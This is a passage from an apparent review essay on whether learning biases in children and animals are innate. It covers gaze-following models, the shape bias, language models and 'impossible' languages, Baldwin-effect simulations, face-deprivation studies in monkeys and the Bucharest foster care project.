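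The model starts with biases of attention and reward, but no prior that heads or eyes point at things. A specialised outcome therefore need not come from a specialised prior. Much of the structure comes from the caregiver, since an infant would gain nothing by following the gaze of a caregiver who looked around at random. Triesch and colleagues also altered the model in ways suggested by research on autism and Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, and gaze-following then appeared late or developed poorly. Quite different alterations had similar effects, so a child's difficulty in following gaze would not by itself show which ingredient was missing.

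The model shows only that these ingredients are enough. Real infants may have others, and Triesch and colleagues allow that an evolved tendency to follow gaze in some situations could help learning get started. Newborns notice an object on a screen faster if a face has just looked towards it. But Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, point out that this happens only when newborns can see the eyes move, so they may simply be responding to motion.

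Training experiments leave a similar doubt. In 1998 Corkum and Moore taught eight-month-olds to follow an adult's gaze by showing them an interesting sight whenever they did. They found it harder to teach infants to look in the opposite direction and concluded that simple learning was not enough. Triesch and colleagues reply that some of the infants may already have been able to follow gaze, and that a turning head draws infants' eyes in the direction it turns. This is hard to resolve because, as in the Beta example, an inherited expectation and eight months of watching people could make infants equally slow to learn the reverse.

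What counts as gaze-following also matters. *Development of Gaze Following*, from I-LABS, a research institute at the University of Washington, describes a test in which an adult turns towards a toy with her eyes either open or closed. A child who follows both turns is tracking heads and does not yet consider whether the adult can see. The model's success at learning from head angles doesn't explain how a child comes to treat closed eyes differently. Prein et al. (2024) model a different part of the skill, namely how people estimate pupil angles and the line of sight they imply. People could make such estimates whether or not they had learned to.

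Nagai and colleagues put the learning account to a more demanding test by training a robot to turn its head towards whatever an experimenter was looking at. When the robot missed, they made random changes to the connections in its neural network, so that movements that worked tended to persist. The robot learned to follow gaze left and right before up and down, because the images of the experimenter's face varied more from side to side.

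Silverstein and colleagues checked whether infants do the same. They showed 40 twelve-month-olds a photograph of a face with an object on each of its four sides, then shifted the eyes towards one object. When the eyes shifted left or right, infants spent 34 per cent of their time looking at objects on the correct one, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. When the eyes shifted up or down, the figure was 18 per cent. Infants had no such trouble looking up or down at an object that appeared without a face. Six-month-olds did not follow gaze horizontally or vertically, and 18-month-olds still followed it only horizontally.

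That new prediction came true. But the robot eventually learned to follow gaze up and down too, and the infants had not done so by 18 months, so the study confirmed only part of the sequence. Someone who thinks infants understand attention could also reply that up-and-down shifts are harder to see in a photograph, and the condition without a face could not rule this out. Silverstein and colleagues accept that evidence for a simple account is usually also compatible with a richer one.

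### Biases that children and networks learn

A bias that guides a two-year-old's learning may come from earlier learning. The clearest evidence concerns words. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, retell a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing or even "undetached parts of rabbits". Children face the same problem with every new word. One bias that helps them is the shape bias, which leads them to expect things with the same name to have the same shape.

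*Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) describes an experiment by Smith and colleagues in which an adult taught 17-month-olds four new names over seven weekly play sessions. Objects that shared a name had the same shape but different colours and materials. By the end, when the children heard an unfamiliar name for an unfamiliar object, they expected the name to apply to other objects of the same shape. Children who did not take part had not formed this bias.

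Feinman and Lake trained simple neural networks in a similar way. Before training, a network matched new objects by shape, rather than by colour or texture, 35 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. After learning to name four kinds of object from three examples of each, it matched by shape 80 per cent of the time, even when none of the shapes, colours or textures in the test had appeared in training. Networks that learned names based on colour developed a colour bias instead, and needed less data to do so.

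Shape, colour and texture started out equal because the experimenters had given each the same share of the network's inputs. A second kind of network worked from images and needed more examples. For this network, the experimenters had to keep texture in a separate channel from colour, because otherwise it would have preferred shape even before training. So a bias can also come from how a learner's senses encode the world, without any belief about names.

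Ritter and colleagues found a shape bias in networks trained to classify a large collection of photographs. The strength of the bias varied greatly between networks with the same design, depending on the random numbers that set their initial connections. If something similar happens in children, some differences between them may come from chance events in development rather than from genes or upbringing.

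The shape bias suggests how a toddler could learn to expect rules by age three, from dozens of games in which adults cared how she did things. This is only an analogy, since no one taught those 17-month-olds about rules. But it means that a strong bias at age three is weak evidence that children are born with it.

### What language models add

Linguists have a similar argument about children's biases. Chomsky and his followers explain the poverty of the stimulus with Universal Grammar, an inborn restriction on which languages children can learn. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text, and in 2026 the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published a long exchange about what they mean for this claim.

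Futrell and Mahowald argue that good learners do not need such strict limits. Very large networks are flexible enough to memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than more restricted ones. They seem to have a soft bias towards simple patterns, which makes some conclusions less likely without ruling them out. Futrell and Mahowald acknowledge that language models need orders of magnitude more language than a child hears.

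Much of the disagreement concerns "impossible" languages, which are invented languages that break the patterns of human ones, for instance by reversing part of each sentence. If language models learn these as easily as English, they presumably lack some human learning bias. Bowers and Mitchell say that models learn many of them about equally well, and that the ones models struggled with were random or scrambled word order differently for each sentence length. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports tests in several languages in which models did not reliably separate real languages from their impossible variants. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) concludes that we can learn nothing from models about the mental structures children use to acquire language.

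In their reply to the commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that every impossible variant in one of the main studies was harder to learn than English. Both sides could be right about that study, because some variants may have been only slightly harder. Futrell and Mahowald also cite an experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Their critics point to brain scans from experiments of this kind, in which a network involving Broca's area, a region important for language, responded differently to impossible languages. If the critics are right, how easily people learn something may not show what mechanism they use to learn it.

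*Not-So-Strange Love* (McCoy, 2026) describes a network that acquired a bias towards certain syllable patterns by training on many sample languages. It could then learn a new language's patterns from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. The biased network could still learn "impossible" patterns, but only with far more data, much as the child with the Beta(8,2) prior can learn that nobody minds. Bowers and Mitchell cite a critique which found that a later attempt to give language models a similar bias did not greatly reduce the data they needed.

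In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) suggest a more modest use for the models. Researchers would change something in a model, see whether it got better at telling possible languages from impossible ones, and explain how the change relates to human minds. For example, many models have nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text. If a weaker memory made them favour human-like languages, this would support the idea that limits on human memory shape languages. The strength of that support would depend on the argument connecting the models' memory to human memory.

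Futrell and Mahowald conclude that language models count against the view that the biases needed for language must be narrowly linguistic and absolute, but not against innate biases in general. That seems right for a learner with vast amounts of text. It leaves open what a child needs to learn language from much less. The same question applies to norms, since a toddler has seen only a limited number of people break rules.

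### What remains of the argument about norms

Stating the dispute as claims about biases rules out some of the usual arguments. The Beta example supports Roige and Carruthers's point that learning is no evidence against an inherited bias, since the child who starts from Beta(8,2) learns from every case she sees. Evidence that social and non-social learning use the same computations isn't evidence against an inherited bias either, because both children apply the same rule. In terms of Heyes's comparison with a computer, two identical processors can start with different estimates stored in them. Nativists also can't infer a specialised prior from a specialised ability such as gaze-following, because the ability may develop without one.

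The two sides can still disagree about whether young children, before adults have corrected them much, learn that an action breaks a rule more readily than they learn an equally regular fact about objects. Researchers could show toddlers that tipping a board makes people frown, or that it sets off an unpleasant buzzer, matching how closely the children watch, how much they dislike each result and how often it occurs. They could then stop the frowns or the buzzer and count how many trials the children take to change their expectations. Faster learning about frowns, or slower unlearning, would reveal a social bias at that age, but not whether the children had inherited it or whether natural selection could have produced it.

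Bayes' rule also does not explain how the children in the example came to recognise a violation and a frown. It takes their prior as given, although priors have to develop too. In tests after hatching, the preference of Gottlieb's ducklings would look like a built-in prior, but it depended on hearing duckling calls before they hatched.

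## Can natural selection build a learned ability into the genes?

A learner's biases can come from natural selection as well as from early experience, and what selection favours may depend on what earlier generations learned. If children learn the same thing for many generations, genes that make it easier to learn may spread, so an ability could be both learned and evolved.

### The Baldwin effect

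In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning can guide genetic evolution, an idea now known as the Baldwin effect. In the usual modern version, animals first learn a useful behaviour, selection then favours genes that supply parts of it, and later generations have less to learn. Waddington described a similar process, which he called genetic assimilation, in which a trait that at first develops only in response to some feature of the environment comes, over generations, to develop without it.

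Ordinary selection can build a learned ability into the genes, although the idea sounds like the discredited theory that parents pass on what they learned during their lives. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

Papineau gives the example of woodpecker finches in *The Cultural Origins of Cognitive Adaptations*. These birds, from the Galápagos Islands, use twigs or cactus spines to probe branches for grubs. A finch has to find a tool, sometimes shape it, hold it in its beak and probe in the right places. A gene that made a bird pick up twigs would be no use if the bird never probed with them. The mutations for all the steps are very unlikely to occur together in one bird, and sexual reproduction would soon separate them if they did. But if finches can learn the whole routine, a gene that supplies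 any one step helps immediately, because the bird has less to learn.

Papineau suspects that human mindreading posed the same problem. Knowing that someone can see you may not help much if you don't know how that will affect what they do. His account explains how such abilities could have gained genetic support, but it doesn't show that they did.

### Twenty switches

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) published what they believed was the first simulation of the effect. Each simulated organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and it gains an advantage only if all 20 are right. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. One allele sets the connection correctly, another sets it incorrectly, and the third, written "?", leaves a switch for the organism to set by learning. The organism learns by trying a random combination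 of settings for these switches on each trial, and it stops if it finds the right one.

Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, lists the parameters. The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, each gene has a 25 per cent chance of being correct, a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and a 50 per cent chance of being "?". Each organism gets up to 1,000 trials. If it succeeds on trial i, its fitness, which determines its chance of reproducing, is

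F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

Fitness ranges from 1 for an organism that never succeeds to 20 for one that needs no trials. A single wrong allele makes success impossible. The chance of having none is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, so only about three of the first thousand organisms can succeed. Typically, one of these has 13 open switches and about an 11 per cent chance of finding the solution in its lifetime.

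If the organisms cannot learn, a network with 19 of its 20 connections correct is no fitter than one with none correct, so the one right combination out of 2²⁰ (more than a million) has to arise by chance. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation never solved the problem without learning. When Harvey re-ran the version with learning, successful organisms usually appeared between the fifth and fifteenth generations. Their descendants then spread rapidly, and the wrong alleles disappeared.

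The advantage of one more correct allele depends on how many switches are still open. These are Harvey's figures for organisms with no wrong alleles.

| Switches left to learning | Expected fitness |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 7.87 |
| 9 | 11.65 |
| 5 | 19.39 |
| 2 | 19.92 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20.00 |

Going from ten open switches to nine raises expected fitness by 48 per cent. Going from two to one raises it by only about 0.2 per cent, because an organism with two open switches will guess the right combination within a few trials anyway. As Hinton and Nowlan pointed out, there is therefore very little selection for fixing the last few switches genetically.

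Harvey thinks weak selection is only part of the explanation. Within about ten generations of the first successful organism, at least half of the population's genes typically come from it. Any "?" alleles that organism carried spread along with its correct ones. Genetic drift, the random change in how common an allele is, can then spread a "?" to the whole population. After that, selection can't bring back the correct allele at that connection unless a mutation supplies one. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one connection had become "?" in every organism by generation 500.

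The right settings never change in this simulation, so keeping a switch open has no benefit, yet some settings remain learnable. When an animal still learns part of a behaviour, we therefore can't assume that flexibility is useful there. Selection has clearly shaped the ability the organisms end up with, but most of them still have to finish it by learning, so calling it either "innate" or "learned" would leave out part of how it came about.

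Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme and unrealistic. Their organisms can recognise the right combination when they find it, and that ability would itself have to evolve first. They also accepted that evolution can find the full solution without learning if partial solutions are useful on their own. Papineau replies that learning could still speed up evolution in such cases, because each part is often more useful when an animal has already learned the others. The simulation shows that learned abilities can gain genetic support, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

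### Animals prepared to learn

The best-known evidence that animals find some associations easier to learn than others comes from a 1966 experiment by Garcia and Koelling. Rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a click. The researchers later made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill then avoided the sweet taste but not the light and click, while the rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

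What the rats learned depended on the combination of signal and consequence. Both groups had met the same signals, so the difference can't be that rats notice tastes more than sounds, or the reverse. Such a bias would make sense as an adaptation, since bad food has a taste and predators make noises. But the rats had been eating and drinking all their lives, so this experiment alone can't show how much of the bias they had learned.

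Cook and Mineka (1989) studied how rhesus monkeys learn fear by watching other monkeys. The observers had grown up in a laboratory and were not afraid of snakes. The researchers showed them videos edited so that another monkey appeared to react with the same terror to a toy snake or to artificial flowers, then measured how willing they were to reach past each object for food. Monkeys that watched the snake video became afraid of snakes, but those that watched the flower video did not become afraid of flowers. Similarly, observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

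The monkeys had to learn this fear, but they learned to fear some things much more readily than others. In a follow-up published in 1990, monkeys learned to use snakes and flowers as signals for food about equally well, so the advantage of snakes seems to be specific to fear. Heyes's explanation for people is that snakes attract more attention, but attention alone does not explain an advantage specific to fear.

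Dunlap and Stephens (2014) observed a bias evolving, unlike the researchers in the two experiments above. They used fruit flies, which reproduce quickly enough for researchers to control their evolutionary history. The flies encountered quinine, a bitter chemical, together with particular colours and odours. In some populations, the odour paired with quinine reliably indicated where a fly should lay her eggs, and the colour did not. In others, colour was the better guide. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odour had been reliable learned more readily to connect quinine with an odour, and less readily to connect it with a colour. The review *Origins of Knowledge* treats this as evidence that animals evolve to learn the associations that were reliable for their ancestors.

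An earlier experiment by Dunlap and Stephens, published in 2009, separated two kinds of stability: how predictable the best action was from generation to generation, and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated that action. Learning did well when the best action varied but experience was a good guide to it. An unlearned preference did better when the best action was much the same in every generation or experience was misleading. So whether selection favours learning in a changing environment depends on what changes.

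Selection can also improve learning without building in what is learned. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports an experiment with a small wasp that lays its eggs in the pupae of other insects. Females found hosts on either a yellow or a blue background, and a day later had to choose between the two colours. In four populations, the researchers bred only from wasps that chose the colour they had been trained on. Within ten generations these populations learned significantly better, while four control populations showed no consistent change. The experiment shows that genetic evolution can change an ability quickly while each animal still has to learn what to do. It doesn't show preparedness, which requires some associations to become easier to learn than others.

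### Why weak biases spread and strong ones decay

The flies and wasps did not learn from one another. When humans learn socially, each generation provides the evidence from which the next one learns, and this may change which biases evolve. Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016) modelled learning, cultural transmission and genetic evolution together in *Culture shapes the evolution of cognition*. Two of the researchers later described the model in separate reviews.

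*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes the simplest version of the model, which has two types of language. Each learner hears utterances from someone in the previous generation, and noise sometimes makes an utterance sound like the other type. The learner uses Bayes' rule to combine this evidence with a prior, then adopts the more probable language. Many genes each contribute a little to the prior. Learners whose language matches that of the people around them have more offspring. Mutation tends to mix genes that favour one type with genes that favour the other, so a strong bias will decay unless selection maintains it.

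As an example with invented numbers, suppose a learner hears four utterances from a speaker of language A, and noise alters each with a probability of 10 per cent. The last three columns give the language she adopts if her prior probability for A is 0.49, 0.51 or 0.99.

| Utterances that sound like B | How often this happens | Prior 0.49 | Prior 0.51 | Prior 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | 94.8% | A | A | A |
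| Two | 4.9% | B | A | A |
| Three | 0.4% | B | B | A |
| Four | 0.01% | B | B | B |

If all the learners have a prior of 0.51, a child who learns from a B speaker will switch to A about 5 per cent of the time, but one who learns from an A speaker will switch to B only about 0.4 per cent of the time. Over many generations, about 93 per cent of people will come to speak A, although each began with almost no preference. Thompson and colleagues call this cultural amplification "unmasking", because the tiny bias now has effects large enough for selection to act on.

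Once nearly everyone speaks A, raising a child's prior for A from 0.49 to 0.51 helps her learn the right language in 4.9 per cent of cases. Raising it from 0.51 to 0.99 helps in only another 0.4 per cent. The evidence from other speakers is usually so clear that a child with a weak bias learns as well as one with a strong bias. Selection therefore does little to maintain a strong bias, an effect called "masking".

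Kirby describes two simulations, one in which learners started with no preference for any type of language and one in which they could at first learn only one type. Both ended with almost everyone speaking the same type and having only a very weak innate bias towards it. But when the researchers removed culture, so that an individual's genes alone determined its language, strong constraints evolved.

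This weakens the inference from a universal behaviour to a strong innate constraint, as *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* also argues. But it doesn't rule out innate bias, because the model predicts that weak biases will evolve quickly, even for something as specific as one type of language. Thompson and colleagues conclude that weak biases should be the default assumption wherever culture is involved. Applied to norms, this would count against the idea that children cannot help seeing rules everywhere, but it would allow for a slight inherited tendency to look for them.

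The result also depends on what selection favours. In this model, a learner gains by ending up with the same language as other people, however long that takes. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, points out that masking does not occur in models where faster learners have more offspring, because a stronger bias towards the right answer always saves time. A toddler who takes months longer than others to find out what makes adults angry might suffer for it. Applying the model to norms therefore requires estimating both whether children eventually learn and how much learning slowly harms them.

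### Culture as a moving target

Even when faster learning is an advantage, languages and customs may change too quickly for genes to adapt to them. Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen modelled a linguistic feature with two possible values. One gene makes a learner quicker to acquire the first value and slower to acquire the second, another does the reverse, and a third is neutral. Genes that match the language spread if it stays the same, but the neutral gene spreads instead if the language changes at even a modest rate.

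Smith explains why by comparing two learners. A neutral learner guesses each of two values with equal probability and takes two trials on average to hit the right one. A learner who guesses the favoured value 80 per cent of the time averages 1.25 trials when the language has that value and five when it has the other. The bias saves 0.75 of a trial in the first case and adds three in the second, so it saves time overall only if the language has the favoured value more than 80 per cent of the time.

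Bart de Boer and Bill Thompson objected that this way of modelling learning makes the penalty for a mismatched bias much larger than the benefit of a matched one. When they removed this imbalance, moderate rates of language change often made little difference to whether specialised genes took over. The outcome also depended on the size of the population and on whether biased learners changed the language. If these learners shift the language towards the value they prefer, it changes less freely.

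Some cultural practices have lasted long enough to affect human genes. Drinking raw animal milk, for instance, led to selection for genes that allow adults to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Whether genes can adapt to a part of culture therefore depends on how quickly that part changes. The rules of a particular game or the foods that a group forbids may change within a generation, so genes could hardly adapt to them. But if every society has had rules of some kind for long enough, a readiness to treat what adults do as a rule would remain useful however often the rules changed. The moving target argument is therefore strong against an instinct for any particular norm but much weaker against the general mechanisms that Sripada and Stich propose.

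### What has selection changed in human social abilities?

In *Sinking In*, Heyes, Chater and Dwyer (2020) accept that the Baldwin effect occurs but argue that it acts mainly on "peripheral" processes and leaves the central processes of learning and inference much the same. Peripheral processes select what information goes into learning and shape the behaviour that comes out, like the scanner and printer in Heyes's comparison with a computer. *Sinking In* applies this argument to taste aversion, fear, language and imitation.

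Some of the animal evidence is compatible with this hypothesis. Fruit flies that learn more readily about odours might have become more sensitive to odours paired with quinine, without any change in their learning rule. The monkey results are harder to explain by attention alone, because snakes had no advantage as signals for food. Supporters of the hypothesis could call a special connection between snakes and the fear response an output process, but this would stretch "peripheral" to include a bias about which things go together, which is close to what many nativists have in mind. The hypothesis is testable only if its supporters specify in advance which processes count as central.

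In *Preparedness in cultural learning*, Turner and Walmsley identify three conditions under which selection favours greater preparedness in learning: certainty, reliability and particular costs. The fly experiments illustrate the first two by varying how predictable the best action was and how well experience indicated it. Papineau describes some of the costs. An animal that relies on learning may never have the right experience, may acquire the behaviour late, and may have less time to learn other things. He weighs these against the loss of flexibility when a gene fixes a behaviour and the environment then changes.

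Turner and Walmsley conclude that these conditions support moderate nativism about imitation. Human anatomy gives an independent reason to take this view seriously. To imitate someone, a child has to connect how a movement looks with how to make it. Human bodies have kept roughly the same shape for a very long time, so the connection between seeing someone raise an arm and raising your own is a much steadier target for natural selection than any custom.

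Heyes thinks children learn these connections by seeing and making movements at the same time, for instance when adults imitate them, or when they look in mirrors or dance in step with others. If nearly all children get enough of this experience, selection may do little to make the learning easier, as in the model of language. If some don't get enough, or if learning late is a disadvantage, a more specific bias could spread. Evidence from newborns has not settled the matter. A 2021 meta-analysis of 336 results did not find clear evidence that newborns imitate, though it did not rule out problems with the methods as the reason. Even a clear negative result would not refute moderate nativism, because prepared learning need not be visible at birth.

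Heyes also uses a version of the moving target argument in *Cognitive Gadgets*, where she writes that distinctively human mechanisms are "tracking targets that move too fast for genetic evolution". Genes that make a gadget less dependent on experience may spread while conditions are stable, but people who carry them will be slower to adjust when conditions change. But she expects selection to preserve changes that help children get information from other people, because these stay useful wherever there are knowledgeable people to learn from.

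Brown, in *Is cultural evolution always fast?*, doubts that gadgets could change as quickly as this argument requires. Brown compares a bow and arrow, which evolved culturally, with the human forelimb, which evolved genetically. Bows can improve quickly because their makers can see how they work, try out many designs in a lifetime and copy good ones from anyone. Limbs improve slowly because mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and because a change to one part of a complex limb is likely to cause problems elsewhere.

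Brown argues that a gadget for imitation would be more like a limb than a bow. It is hidden in the brain, so people cannot see how it works or which experiences built it. Dancing in step might help children learn to imitate, but people dance for pleasure and to feel part of a group, so they would be unlikely to notice if a new style of dance made children worse at imitating. Nor can an adult easily replace the way she imitates, as an archer of any age can learn a better design and build a new bow. Useful changes to a gadget would therefore be rare and spread slowly, mostly through children.

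Brown says that this makes the absence of genetic support for gadgets more puzzling, but does not take it as a refutation of gadgets, for which Heyes has separate evidence. The argument is persuasive against the assumption that anything people inherit culturally must evolve quickly, but it doesn't show that selection has built gadgets into the genes. Masking could prevent that even if a gadget hardly changed for thousands of years, provided that children learned it reliably and easily. Heyes can also accept that gadgets change slowly and argue that genes change even more slowly. To decide between these possibilities, researchers would need to know how long particular ways of imitating or reading minds have stayed the same, and nobody has a record of how people did either before they could write.

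## What does the dispute become when stated as claims about developmental robustness?

Developmental robustness is the degree to which an outcome still develops when a specified feature of the environment or organism changes. For example, researchers can find out what children need today in order to imitate, although nobody can recover how people imitated before writing existed. A claim about robustness differs from a claim about learning bias, which describes what a learner brings to the data at a particular age. However, a learning bias can itself be the outcome whose robustness is in question.

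### The form of a complete claim

A complete claim has the form "ability A develops to standard S when factor F varies over range R." For the toddler who scolds the puppet, A is objecting when someone breaks the rules of a new game. S could be protesting more when tipping the board is a mistake than when it is not, as three-year-olds did in the 2008 experiment. F could be how often adults correct the child at home, and R could run from never to fifty times a day. The resulting claim is true or false, and evaluating it doesn't require deciding whether the protest is innate.

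Changing any part of a robustness claim can change the answer. The two-year-olds in that experiment protested selectively if commands count as protest, but not if protest requires the vocabulary of rules. The answer also depends on the range of variation considered. Gottlieb's mallard embryos needed to hear calls at roughly the normal rate, so their preference might be robust to small changes in the rate but not to large ones. Other conditions matter too, since hearing the call after hatching could make up for silence in the egg.

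Robustness to one factor implies nothing about robustness to another. A mallard duckling's preference develops without a mother but not without duckling calls. Calling an ability "robust" without naming a factor is therefore as uninformative as calling it innate.

### Where robustness comes from

Robustness can come from an organism's own ability to compensate for a change. The goat born with paralysed forelegs learned to walk on two legs because its bones and muscles adjusted to the strain. Canalization, in Mameli and Bateson's strict sense, is internal robustness that comes from an evolved protective mechanism.

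Robustness can also come from redundant experience. Suppose any one of three experiences is enough for a child to develop an ability, and each independently reaches 90 per cent of children. Only one child in a thousand will miss all three, so 99.9 per cent will develop the ability. If a researcher removes one of the experiences, the figure falls only to 99 per cent, and a study of a hundred children would probably show no effect. The researcher might conclude that the ability doesn't depend on experience, although a child who missed all three would never develop it.

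A third source of robustness is a culture that reliably supplies what children need. Where every child goes to school, most children learn to read whether or not their parents read to them. Schools can also compensate for differences between homes, as when a teacher spends more time with a child who has fallen behind. Reading is then robust to differences in what parents do, but only as long as there are schools.

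An ability can therefore be robust even if genetic evolution did not shape it for its task. Heyes could agree with Sripada and Stich that children come to follow norms in an enormous range of homes, and credit this to the many people who praise, correct and talk to them. An ability can also be fragile without being learned, just as thalidomide can disrupt the growth of limbs even though that growth does not involve learning. To find the source of an ability's robustness, researchers have to remove the factors likely to support it, sometimes several at once, and see what still develops.

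### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Newborns turn their eyes and heads to follow face-like patterns. *Face processing in animal models*, a 2024 review, attributes this kind of preference to "hard-wired mechanisms" that humans share with other primates. Other researchers think newborns respond to simple visual features that faces happen to have. Either way, the preference seems to need very little experience of faces. But even a baby a few hours old has usually seen some faces, so researchers have raised monkeys without letting them see any.

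Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, kept infant Japanese macaques from seeing any faces for six months to two years. He reported that when they were then shown photographs, they preferred both human and monkey faces to other objects and could tell individual faces of either species apart. For the next month, each monkey saw either human faces or monkey faces. Soon afterwards, the monkeys were good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen but had great difficulty with the other species.

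If Sugita is right, monkeys' preference for faces is robust to seeing no faces for up to two years. Their ability to tell faces apart also survives this deprivation, but a month of seeing only one species' faces narrows it to that species. So seeing only monkey faces would harm the monkeys' ability to tell human faces apart more than seeing no faces at all.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, studied a different outcome, the formation of "face patches". These are small brain regions in adult macaques that respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. The researchers wore welders' masks while raising three rhesus macaques by hand. They played with the monkeys several times a day and gave them toys and moving, fur-covered surrogates. The monkeys could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Four control monkeys grew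 up among other monkeys.

Brain scans showed four or five face patches in the control monkeys, in the usual places. In the deprived monkeys, the response to faces was weak, inconsistent between scans or absent. They did have regions that responded to hands, bodies and scenes, all of which they had seen. Their hand regions averaged 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202 in the controls. Their general map of the visual field also looked normal. The deprivation had therefore not simply damaged their vision. There were only three deprived monkeys, but each showed the same pattern over repeated scans.

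The two experiments gave different results on whether the preference for faces survives deprivation. Arcaro and colleagues let their monkeys look freely at pictures. In the 19 pictures that clearly showed both faces and hands, all four controls looked more at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands. Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys learn to look at faces because faces matter in their daily lives. They also point out that, in Sugita's figures, the deprived monkeys' preference for faces over objects was not statistically significant, and neither was their ability to tell faces apart.

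That criticism weakens Sugita's evidence, but it doesn't show that his monkeys had no preference, since a real but modest preference can easily fall short of statistical significance. The monkeys in the later experiment also had a harder choice. They had seen the hands but not the faces of the people who fed and played with them, so a monkey might prefer a face to a hammer and still prefer a hand to a face.

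Age could explain some of the disagreement too. Arcaro and colleagues did not show the deprived monkeys pictures of faces until they were more than 90 days old, to avoid exposing them to faces early in life. *Face processing in animal models* cites work on three-week-old rhesus macaques, also raised without faces, as support for an early, rough representation of faces. A monkey might begin with a preference for faces and lose it within three months if it never sees one. Arcaro and colleagues consider a similar possibility but think such a predisposition would be weak and hard to distinguish from learning. Testing the same deprived monkeys in their first weeks and again at three months would help, although the first test would have to show them something like a face.

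An early preference can exist without a specialised brain region ever forming, because the two have different requirements. Normally raised monkeys look more at faces long before their face patches appear, at around 150 to 200 days of age. Arcaro and colleagues propose that looking helps to build the patches. At birth, the visual parts of the brain already contain a map in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field. When a monkey looks straight at faces, it repeatedly activates the part of the map for the centre of its gaze. This strengthens some connections there, and cells that respond to similar features end up close together. Scenes extend to the edges of view, so regions for scenes form elsewhere on the map.

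On this account, a monkey could be born ready to look at anything with two dark spots above a third and still not develop face patches if its cells never had faces to respond to. The account also doesn't need a genetic plan for a face region to explain why the patches appear in consistent positions in normal monkeys, since monkeys start with the same map and look at faces in the same way.

Timing may also matter. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review, reports that the deprived monkeys' face regions never became as strong as normal, even after the monkeys began to see faces. The regions may have a critical period for development, or the monkeys may have kept looking less at faces and so got less of the experience that builds the regions.

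In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the photographs used to train AlexNet, an artificial neural network that classifies images. The network could still recognise faces as a category and tell them apart without significant loss, and parts of it responded selectively to faces, though they were less specialised than usual. Its face processing was therefore robust to the loss of faces if judged by performance, but not if judged by degree of specialisation. Unlike a monkey, AlexNet doesn't choose where to look and learned from labelled pictures, so the result doesn't predict what a monkey will do. But it shows that a system can learn enough from other objects to recognise faces and tell them apart, so a monkey that can tell faces apart need not have inherited knowledge of faces.

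### Foster care in Bucharest

No one could ethically raise a child without human faces, but governments have raised many children with very little individual care. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in April 2001, compared foster care with life in Romanian institutions. The researchers recruited 136 children between about 6 and 31 months old, with an average age of 22 months, from all six of the city's institutions for young children. They excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually large or small head. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how they drew names from a hat to assign 68 of the children to foster families that the project had found and trained. The other 68 received "care as usual", which at first generally meant staying in the institution. The researchers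 also recruited 72 children of similar ages who had always lived with their families.

Because the first two groups were assigned by drawing names from a hat, a reliable difference between them is good evidence that foster care had an effect. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (2024) found that, at age 16, the foster care group was reliably less irritable than the group that had received care as usual. In robustness terms, the factor is the kind of care, the range runs from prolonged institutional care to a trained foster family, and adolescents' irritability is not robust to that change.

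Comparisons with the children who had never lived in an institution are less secure, because nobody assigned children to institutions at random. Children placed in institutions may have differed from the others in their genes, their mothers' health during pregnancy, or whatever led their families to give them up. If foster children still have difficulties that family-reared children don't, their early months in an institution are a likely cause, but random assignment to foster care does not rule out these other causes.

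The comparison between the two institutional groups probably understates the importance of care. The project's policy was not to interfere with the care-as-usual group, so those children could leave if a family became available. Most stayed in institutions until they were five, but *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that many later moved to some kind of family placement. By about age 12, children in the two groups had spent from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* (2025) notes that some foster placements also broke down. If foster care lowered a problem score by 10 points, but 40 per cent of the care-as-usual group moved to families and benefited just as much, comparing the groups by their original assignment would show a difference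 of only 6 points.

The effect of age at placement is harder to establish. The study of irritability examined it as one possible reason why some children benefited more from foster care than others. But the researchers randomly assigned children to foster care and did not randomise their age at placement. A child placed at 30 months has also spent two years longer in an institution than a child placed at 6 months, so worse results among children placed later could come from missing a critical period or from more deprivation. Separating these explanations would require comparing children who had spent equally long in institutions but at different ages, which is difficult when nearly all of them entered as babies.

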